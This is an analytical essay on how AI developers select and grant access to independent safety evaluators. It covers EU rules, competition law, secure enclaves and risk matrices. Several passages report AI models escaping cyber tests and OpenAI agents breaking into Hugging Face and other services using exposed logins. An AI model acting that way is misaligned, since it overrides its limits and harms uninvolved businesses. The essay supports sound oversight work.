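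METR reviewed the method and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the danger that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first assessments to reach level 1 of their four-level scale, which measures how much confidence an audit can justify. They consider level 1 the peak of current practice and do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

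Evaluators are often as short of time as they are of access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. A short window is less of a problem when an evaluator only needs to rerun tests it built for an earlier model, but much more of one when something goes wrong. If an evaluator discovers on the last day of a three-day test that a software fault has spoiled the results, a five-day window leaves no time for a second full run, while a 20-day window leaves time for five more.

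Brundage and colleagues list several common faults of this kind. Some appear only after hours of testing, which strict query limits can slow. Developers also update models during an evaluation, which can invalidate earlier results, and evaluators have few ways to detect the change.

Evaluators' behaviour can also affect what access they get. After incidents in outside cyber tests of its models, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and of what it expects from evaluators on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Developers may come to require a secure test environment before granting access, much as watch brands require a clean, well-equipped workshop before supplying parts. That would be reasonable, since a model that escapes from a test can harm people outside it.

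### Who may publish, and who pays

OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that it describes as illustrative. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in non-commercial research if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. The same excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the contract's terms as confidential.

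Another excerpt is more permissive. It ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial findings from the publicly available version of a model without approval. But the most informative tests of a dangerous ability often use a version that does not refuse requests and is never released to the public. Under either excerpt, an evaluator would generally need OpenAI's permission to publish those results soon after the test.

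OpenAI does give permission in some cases. It lists reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1, all published after OpenAI reviewed them. The approval rule is therefore not a ban, but readers cannot tell from these reports what OpenAI asked evaluators to remove, if anything.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some decline the payment, but others may have few alternatives because philanthropic funding is unpredictable and insufficient, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press. The article proposes that developers pay into a common fund so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they test.

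### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the related duties in the EU's AI Act. Many leading developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The rules on evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted the chapter for the most advanced models and expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies.

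The Code treats evaluation before and after release differently:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Give an adequate number of independent outsiders free access |
| Access | Adequate for the test, including activations and gradients where appropriate | The most capable released version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
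| Must the developer publish selection criteria? | No | Yes |
| Limit on delaying publication | None stated | 30 business days, with rare exceptions |
| Main exceptions | The model is no riskier than an earlier safe one, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | The model is no riskier than an earlier safe one |

Developers therefore have to publish their criteria only for access after release. Before release, when an evaluation could still delay or prevent a launch, the Code leaves the choice of evaluator largely to the developer. It requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk being evaluated and experience testing models, keep information secure, and protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Its examples of suitable qualifications for teams that test models include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used test of their own design, and three years' work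 in the field.

A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, provided that it searched early and takes the extra uncertainty into account. The Code mentions a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search, but does not require it. Such a call followed by 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks, plus time to choose an evaluator and agree a contract. The developer could hold the call while still training the model, so a tight launch schedule is a poor reason to skip it. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommends a stricter rule, under which only a failed four-week search would excuse a developer from using an outside evaluator.

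The word "appropriate" gives developers more discretion. The Code defines it as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through "best practices", the "state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues count black-box access as best practice, grey-box access as the state of the art and white-box access as more innovative. This is their interpretation, and the Commission has not adopted it in the Code.

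On their reading, if most developers refuse access to activations, they help keep it out of best practice, because the Code defines best practice as the methods developers themselves accept as best. But the Code's recitals state that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. A developer that offers only queries for a much more capable model would therefore have a weak but not hopeless case.

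The Code has a firmer definition of an "independent external" evaluator, which must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. A single modest fee probably would not create financial dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would find the definition much harder to meet.

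After release, the developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published disclosure procedure and do not misuse their access. It may delay publication of their findings for up to 30 business days after learning of them, or longer if exceptionally necessary. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published contain no such deadline, but those contracts cover evaluations before release, to which the Code's limit does not apply.

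The European Commission has begun to deal with qualifications too. In March 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* (2025) that a network the Commission was building might produce a shortlist of qualified reviewers. The Commission has also invited experts to a workshop on qualification and independence requirements. It has a separate power to examine models itself, and the rules for using that power took effect in August 2026 under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

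### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also tried to set minimum terms. In December 2025 eight organisations from the United States and Britain, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum's first standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version to 4 December 2025.

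Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1's requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This makes the access required depend on what is being evaluated, which fits the evidence that some audits need only queries and others need model internals. But they object that AEF-1, like the Code, does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator who both accept the standard can still disagree about whether a search for backdoors requires access to activations.

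AEF-1 could save both sides time negotiating contracts, and an evaluator could cite it when refusing a poor offer. But it cannot make a developer accept its terms. If one evaluator turns down a five-day contract and another accepts it, the developer still gets an outside evaluation. Developers are also trying to influence the standards while they are still taking shape. OpenAI hopes to inform them with *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design valid tests.

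### Models that developers keep for internal use

A developer may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors typically cannot see these internal systems. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, it also estimated how capable OpenAI's later models might become, partly from private statements about the company's expectations and plans. Such indirect evidence is useful for forecasting, but it cannot replace testing a model that employees already use.

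The Code does not fully close this gap. It requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, but developers can run those themselves. The full assessment, which carries the duty to bring in outside evaluators, is due no later than just before the model goes on the market. The access required after release also covers only models on the market. A developer that never puts a model on the market could therefore avoid most of the rules on outside evaluators.

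The dispute over watch repair offers no guidance on access to unreleased AI models, because it concerned watches that owners had already bought, and nobody asked Rolex to let independent watchmakers examine prototypes. Unlike a watch, an AI system can cause harm before its release, from inside the company that made it.

### Would developers pass the test for watch brands?

The General Court asked whether watch brands chose repairers by objective criteria of quality, applied the same criteria to everyone, needed such a system, and demanded no more than necessary. AI developers have a good case that they need some selection, since a careless evaluator could leak secrets or let a model without safeguards do damage, but they have difficulty meeting the other three conditions.

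The Code's requirements on expertise and security are objective enough, and resemble a watch brand's demands for training and equipment. Current practice is less clearly objective because, according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators depend on a good relationship with the developer for access to future models. That relationship is unrelated to an evaluator's competence, just as a shop's location is unrelated to its watchmaker's skill.

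The court did not require watch brands to publish their criteria, but outsiders can hardly check whether the brands meet its conditions unless the criteria are public. WatchGuy could dispute Swatch Group's equipment list because he had a copy of it. Evaluators seeking access to a model before its release often have no comparable document to challenge.

A developer can treat evaluators uniformly and still give them different access. An evaluator testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks needs a version that does not refuse requests, while one measuring bias may not. Giving one cyber evaluator five days and another, equally qualified and secure, 20 days for the same test would be discriminatory without a good reason. Confidential contracts make comparing evaluators' terms almost impossible, so a developer that treats them fairly may have no way to prove it.

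Developers do worst on **openness to qualified applicants**. The watch brands took applications, so the absence of known refusals counted in their favour. A developer that works by invitation may receive no formal applications, and so have none to refuse. The absence of known refusals would then be even weaker evidence of openness than it was for the watch brands.

Security rules can be strict and still proportionate if they vary with the access each evaluator has. An evaluator who only queries a released model does not need the same protections as one who handles activations from an unreleased model. A small non-profit might reasonably object to a single expensive standard for both, as independent watchmakers objected to buying equipment they would seldom use.

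Requiring a developer's approval for publication is harder to justify. A developer can protect secrets by checking a report for specific confidential details and protect accuracy by sending corrections, so neither purpose requires a general power to approve the report. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

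A very short testing period can also fail this condition, even if every evaluator gets the same number of days. If a developer allows five days for work that needs 20, no evaluator can do a proper test.

### Could a refused auditor bring a competition claim?

A watchmaker who complains about a refusal to supply wants to buy parts from the brand. In AI evaluation, the roles are often reversed, and the evaluator sells a service to the developer. This is why one of OpenAI's contract excerpts refers to the evaluator as "Supplier". A developer that turns such an evaluator away is declining to hire a contractor, and competition law seldom forces a company to hire one.

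An auditor who works for someone else is closer to the independent repairer. Suppose an insurer will cover a hospital's use of a model only after an auditor of its own choice has examined the internals, and the developer refuses access. The auditor now needs an input that only the developer can provide. To bring a claim under Article 102, it would first have to establish that the developer is dominant, perhaps by treating access to each developer's models as a separate market, as the European Commission did with each brand's parts. It would then face the three conditions that the General Court applied to the watch brands:

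1. **The refusal would eliminate all effective competition.** This is the auditor's biggest problem. If the developer admits three other auditors, they can still compete for the insurer's business, just as authorised repairers still competed for watch repairs.
2. **The developer has no objective justification.** It would cite security and trade secrets. The strength of that defence depends on whether it could have given access safely.
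3. **Access is indispensable.** The auditor's case is strong if the work requires internals, because nobody else can supply them for a closed model. It is weak if queries to the public version would be enough.

A developer that admits no auditors would leave no competition among them, but it could reply that it does not sell audits and gains nothing in that market. A similar argument helped Swatch Group in its case against Cousins in Bern.

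That reply would be weaker if developers began to sell evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, though as a reciprocal exercise. A developer that sold safety assessments of products built on its models, but refused rival assessors the access it gave its own staff, would look much more like a watch brand that keeps repairs for itself.

Developers would also face a more serious complaint if they agreed with each other to shut out a critical evaluator. Article 101 covers agreements between companies, and the American case against the Swiss watch industry included an alleged boycott. Sharing good practice through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum does not raise the same concern, unless the members use it to agree on whom to exclude.

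A lone auditor would therefore probably lose. A non-profit that gives its findings away might struggle even to identify a market in which the refusal harmed competition. A successful claim would protect only competition between auditors. Three lenient auditors competing for a developer's approval could satisfy competition law while giving the public very little protection.

### What a developer would have to change

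To meet the standard that the General Court applied to watch brands, a developer would need to make several changes to a system based on invitations:

1. **Set criteria for each kind of access, before release as well as after.** They should cover expertise, security and independence, and become stricter as the access gets deeper. Publishing them would let applicants prepare and outsiders check.
2. **Accept applications from anyone.** Written reasons for each refusal would let a rejected evaluator correct a fault, or show that the developer had admitted someone with the same fault.
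3. **Offer standard terms.** Evaluators doing the same test would get the same model version, time and publication rights unless the developer could explain the difference.
4. **Drop conditions that go further than quality or security requires.** The right to approve reports would become a right to remove specific secrets and propose corrections within a fixed time.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also recommends giving evaluators security of tenure, through access programmes that last several years and put their terms, duration and renewal in writing for participants. It applies this test to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents, where the duration and renewal terms were not public. The watch judgment required nothing similar, and watchmakers attribute to Rolex a clause that does the opposite by letting either side close a parts account without notice.

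The second change would be the hardest, because a developer cannot admit evaluators as easily as a brand can sell parts. Each evaluator needs computing power and staff help, often in the same few weeks before a launch. A cap on numbers would not fully fit the court's test, since it could exclude people who meet every quality criterion. A developer could reduce the unfairness by rotating places. If 12 cyber evaluators qualified and it could support four at a time, each would evaluate every third release.

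Developers may have few applicants to turn away for now. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of leading models, and evaluators already choose which developers to work with, partly based on how dangerous a model might be and how much they expect to learn. This shortage makes it easier for a developer to give access to every evaluator who qualifies, and gives it less reason to rely on private invitations.

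## Why developers keep models secret, and how access can be given safely

A developer that published its criteria and took applications would still have to decide how much each evaluator may see. It could refuse deep access for fear of stolen weights, leaked design secrets, misuse of model versions that lack safeguards, demands on staff time, legal exposure or embarrassing findings. Preventing theft can justify strict limits, but the prospect of embarrassment justifies little more than a short delay.

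### The developer's reasons

Theft of the weights is the most serious risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A thief pays none of that and can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The risk grows with the number of copies. If ten evaluators each hold a copy for five years, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

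In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a taskforce of the British defence think tank RUSI, lists this leak alongside other incidents. None of the others involved an outside evaluator leaking a closed model's secrets, but few evaluators have had access to much that they could leak.

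Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who works for several developers can also accidentally pass on design secrets. If an auditor learns a training trick at one company and asks a rival why it doesn't use that trick, the rival learns of it from the question. Such secrets are valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that gained 16 months of improvements at once could cut a $100 million computing bill to $25 million.

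Even grey-box access can reveal part of a model's design. A language model's last layer turns *d* activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. If *d* is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but every list is a mixture of the same 4,000 patterns. An evaluator who collects 5,000 varied lists can calculate how many independent patterns they contain. That number is *d*, which indicates the model's size.

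Misuse is a concern because testing a model for dangerous abilities often requires a version that doesn't refuse requests. A malicious evaluator could use that version to plan a real cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also lose control of a model, as happened in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remains.

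Deep access also takes staff time. Someone has to build the secure system, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may be too busy. In the weeks before a launch, the same engineers may be fixing safety faults. A developer short of staff can reasonably limit how many evaluations run at once, but the shortage doesn't justify refusing them all.

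Legal exposure gives developers two different reasons to keep training data secret. The data can contain personal information, and showing it to outsiders may break privacy law. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) gives the example of an audit for biased lending, which might require personal data about loan applicants. Bucknall and colleagues also mention that developers have an incentive to keep datasets secret to protect themselves from copyright claims, which may be valid.

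The best argument for suppressing embarrassing findings is that they can mislead. A model tested without its safeguards may give frightening answers that no customer could obtain, and an early result may be wrong. Publishing an unfixed weakness can also help attackers. These are reasons to let the developer correct errors and repair faults first, but they don't justify hiding an accurate finding afterward.

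| Reason for refusing | Whom secrecy protects | What the reason can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The developer and the public | Refusing to hand out copies |
| Leaks of design secrets | Mainly the developer | Limits on details, and on auditors' work for rivals |
| Misuse of unsafe versions | Mainly the public | Vetting, monitoring and secure test environments |
| Staff time | The developer | A cap on simultaneous evaluations |
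| Legal exposure | People in the data, for privacy; only the developer, for copyright | Masking personal data |
| Embarrassing findings | Only the developer, once it has fixed any dangerous flaw | A short delay and a chance to correct errors |

When a developer gives no reason for withholding access, outsiders can't tell which of these interests it is protecting. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes such a case from September 2026. Anthropic had not explained the decision when the article appeared. It may have had a good security reason or been short of staff.

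### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

Keeping the weights secret does not stop distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company needs only the access an ordinary customer has.

In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models over millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among developers and used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional bans.

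Some details in the advisory look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek used distillation for two of its models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it distilled includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out later. This weakens the account of DeepSeek's campaign more than the general accusation. The agencies also acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale and to the breach of American companies' terms.

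None of the alleged distillation campaigns required stolen weights, so refusing auditors the weights would not have prevented them. But some forms of grey-box access would make it possible to distill a model with fewer queries, because the probabilities of possible next words reveal more about the model than its text output alone.

The model's written-out reasoning is also valuable because it contains steps as well as answers. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper. A developer therefore has grounds to limit how much raw reasoning an evaluator can save. But an evaluator who needs 10,000 examples is asking for far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the American accusations.

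Defences against distillation can also spoil audits. The agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An evaluator who sends thousands of similar questions from a new account could easily look suspicious, and would then unknowingly test altered answers. Developers should exempt evaluators from this defence, which requires evaluators to identify themselves.

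### A lost margin and a leaked model

A watch brand that sells parts to independent repairers may lose repair income, but the loss is limited and the brand can stop it. Suppose a brand earns 200 francs per repair and loses 1,000 repairs a year by selling parts, which comes to 200,000 francs a year. If it stops selling parts after two years, it has lost 400,000 francs and can start winning the work back.

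A developer cannot recall a copied set of weights, so cutting off an evaluator after a leak recovers nothing. If a leak would cost $100 million and giving an evaluator a copy carries a 1% chance of causing it, the expected cost is $1 million. These figures exclude harm to anyone whom criminals attack with the model. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but they keep any dangerous abilities.

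The developer therefore has a stronger case for restricting access than a brand that wants to protect its repair margin. Whether the developer can justify refusing access altogether depends on whether there is a safer way to provide it. If an auditor can do the same work through a system that cuts the chance of a leak to 0.01%, the expected cost falls to $10,000 plus the price of the system. A developer that still refuses has to explain why the audit isn't worth that much. If no such system exists, refusal is far easier to defend.

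### Structured access through an interface

With structured access, the auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers instead of receiving the model. For example, the auditor might have the servers record the activations in one layer while the model answers 1,000 questions, then return the activations or a summary of them. A well-designed interface could also offer gradients and fine-tuning without giving out the weights.

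The interface can make copying the weights very slow. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends isolating networks and limiting how much data can leave them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days, so a thief with 20 days of access could get at most 2% of them.

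That limit would also restrict the auditor. If a layer has 10,000 activations of two bytes each, its activations for a 1,000-token answer take up 20 megabytes, and the auditor could download them for only 50 such answers a day. A better arrangement is to run the whole analysis on the developer's servers and send the auditor only the result, such as a lie detector's score for each answer. The auditor can then examine many more answers while less data leaves the servers.

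Design details can still leak through the results. The evaluator's secrets are also at risk, because a developer that runs the servers may see the evaluator's questions, which may later end up in training data. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between what the developer wants to keep private and what the evaluator needs from it. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information also overlaps with what the developer needs.

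Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and this has already affected testing. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test. The test's makers withheld their fully private questions because the model ran on OpenAI's own interface.

Government institutes have had good results from non-public access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the American institute CAISI found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI's testers also had versions of OpenAI's models that did not refuse requests. These cases show that a developer can gain from letting skilled outsiders in, but they involved tests of safeguards, so they are weak evidence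 about interfaces to activations or gradients.

The main burdens are building the interface and supporting its users. The auditor also has to trust that the servers run the right model and return genuine results. A version number helps only if the developer uses it honestly.

### Work on the developer's premises

An auditor who works at the developer's offices can use its computers, read confidential documents and question staff. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. These make it hard to carry away a terabyte of weights, but the auditor will still remember what the documents said.

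Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work but describe it as currently unfeasible, mainly for political reasons. No international AI authority can send inspectors abroad, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of espionage. These objections are much weaker when a company invites auditors voluntarily, which they support as an interim step.

Working on site does not guarantee deep access, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach found at OpenAI's offices. It also takes time from both sides, and evaluators may have to work without their usual tools. On-site work suits reviews of documents and live systems better than tests that take weeks to run.

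### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. A developer and an evaluator can use one to run a test together without showing each other the weights or the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure with these main steps:

1. One side starts an enclave with software that both sides trust.
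2. The chip produces a hash, a short fingerprint of that software, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, since any change to the software would alter it.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test, both encrypted on the way.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the computation. Either side may black out parts of its code if the software can confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
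5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In principle, the auditor can run any analysis that the developer approves, including one that uses activations. The results can still reveal secrets, so both sides check the code. An attacker might also learn something from the timing of messages between chips. The whole system depends on the chip's secret key, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

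The first trial, in 2024, used harmless stand-ins. The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and AISI to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which many developers would not accept.

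In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the costs with a compressed version of Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Their enclave worked only with ordinary processors, so they also ran the model on a graphics processor for comparison.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
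| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the price, and using an ordinary processor caused most of the remaining difference. For 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the enclave would need almost 13 days and the graphics processor less than three hours. The lower score came mainly from compressing the model and limiting how much text it could read at once, so an audit of a reduced model may not be accurate for the full one.

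Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which removes much of this overhead. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia, the chip's maker, not from their own trial.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a leading company's proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

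The trial fell short of the design in several ways. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it to allow a full inspection would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own service verified the enclave. Because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped confirm that the cloud was secure, an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had good reason to object.

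The evaluators also tested only the model's answers, not its activations, so the trial did more to protect their questions than to deepen their access. Trask and colleagues give no safety scores for the model. Their paper is evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets on a fairly small commercial model. Larger models need many connected chips, a setup nobody in the project has tried yet.

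The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, not computing power, so standard contracts and reusable test code would probably help more than faster chips. Commercial services are also making the technology more familiar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and lets users check which version is running.

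### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights *W*, which works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about *W* but prevents the developer from changing *W* later.
2. The auditor sends an input *x*.
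3. The developer returns the output *y* and a proof that *y* = *f*<sub>*W*</sub>(*x*), where *f*<sub>*W*</sub> is the model with the committed weights.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing *W*.

A valid proof would almost completely rule out the swapped answers that detectors struggled to recognise in Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits. It would not show whether the model was safe, or whether customers used the same model, unless the developer proved that too.

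Someone could still copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation, but the proof doesn't make this easier. The obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe these proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach. If a proof made each one-second answer take 1,000 seconds, 10,000 answers would take almost 116 days on one machine. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear whether such proofs could handle the largest language models.

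Homomorphic encryption, a related method, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so an evaluator could analyse a model without decrypting its weights. Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models. Neither method can yet practically replace an enclave in a large audit, so a developer can't reasonably be expected to offer either for every test. Proofs for a small random sample of answers could still deter cheating.

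### Legal duties

Contracts and laws can make developers more willing to give auditors technical access. Common terms include confidentiality duties, penalties for breaches, training in handling secrets and rules on conflicts of interest. These terms are most useful for protecting what auditors remember, which no enclave can erase. For instance, a developer could ask that auditors who saw its training methods not work on a rival's model for a year.

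Legal duties are much less useful after model weights leak. An evaluator with $5 million in assets cannot pay for a $100 million loss, and a court order cannot retrieve every copy from the internet. Developers should therefore use technical limits as well as contracts when an auditor works with the most valuable material.

Evaluators need legal protection as well. NTIA points out that researchers risk claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or evading controls on a system. Several organisations that commented to the agency wanted a safe harbour that would protect research into AI risks from such claims. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise, a clause meant to guard trade secrets could stop an auditor from reporting a serious danger.

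Financial auditors and many AI evaluators already work under confidentiality duties, so giving auditors access on those terms is practical. The main drawbacks are lawyers' fees and delay.

### The RUSI taskforce's recommendations

RUSI's taskforce tried to match each kind of access with its risks and suitable safeguards. It held three workshops between October and December 2025, and the report reflects discussions with 39 experts, including staff of leading developers. Google, itself a developer, helped to pay for this study of how much protection developers need, though that doesn't invalidate the advice.

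Hurel and colleagues rated seven kinds of access against eight risks. The table gives part of their matrix.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |
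| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |

Deeper access is not always riskier. Queries received a higher risk rating than reading a model's internals for bypassing safeguards, because attackers can do this with ordinary prompts. Hurel and colleagues consider changing the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, since it could let an attacker plant a backdoor or remove safety controls.

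The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The "reading internals" category is also too broad to settle what access an auditor should get, because it covers both activations and weights. Its high rating for theft is weak evidence of the risk from an interface that returns a few activations but never releases the weights.

The recommended safeguards depend on the risk:

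- **Theft:** enclaves, systems that block exports, logs of each session, staff screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards.
- **Rebuilding the model's abilities:** access only to what the test needs, reviews of query patterns and a contractual ban on collecting data for distillation.
- **Bypassing safeguards:** isolated fine-tuning, time limits for attack tests and agreed procedures for reporting weaknesses.
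- **Harmful use:** vetting of evaluators, a duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours and legal protection for good-faith research.
- **Accidents, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts:** security training, hardware keys, automatic expiry of access and prompt notice of breaches.

Developers are responsible for all the technical safeguards and share responsibility for most procedures and all contractual terms. This division is sensible because only the developer can build controls into its own systems. But it also makes evaluators depend on the developer to create the conditions for safe access.

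A developer that reviews an evaluator's query patterns to catch distillation may also learn the content of a secret test. An automatic check inside an enclave could look for suspicious query volumes without showing the questions to the developer's staff.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend wider changes. Developers, evaluators and policymakers should first adopt common terms for access, possibly the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, and specify what access each test needs. They should then agree how to grant, monitor and end access, with help from cybersecurity experts. Evaluators would request only what a test needs, and developers would make it technically difficult to take more. Finally, all three groups should share information about incidents, use it to correct the risk ratings, and coordinate across countries so that evaluators don't face contradictory rules.

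These recommendations address theft, leaks and misuse well, and shared procedures would save staff time. They help much less when a developer refuses access because it fears an embarrassing result. The safeguards assume that the developer has already decided to grant access, and the taskforce did not define how much access is sufficient. An evaluator could meet every security requirement in the report and still have no way to challenge a refusal.

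## What changes when a company chooses its own examiner

An evaluator who cannot challenge a developer's refusal of access has good reason to avoid one, and the simplest way may be to go easy on the developer. An authorised watch repairer doesn't face a similar temptation, because the brand, the repairer and the owner all want the watch to work. They may disagree about the price or how much work the watch needs, but the brand gains nothing from a repair that fails. A brand that picks skilled repairers therefore usually also serves the owner.

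A developer that picks its own auditors is choosing who may find fault with it. It has some interest in a thorough audit, since fixing a fault before release is usually cheaper than dealing with a scandal afterwards. But a serious finding can also delay a launch, worry customers or attract regulators. A developer that wants to avoid these problems can choose an auditor who is unlikely to make such a finding.

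### Who pays for a missed danger

A bad watch repair harms one owner, who will probably notice it and can take the watch back. If the brand guaranteed the work, the brand pays to fix it. But a danger that an auditor misses in an AI model can harm people who never dealt with the developer.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed businesses that had no part in choosing OpenAI's evaluators. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI's models also targeted a customer of another AI company and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident afterwards did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations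 of the worst incidents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

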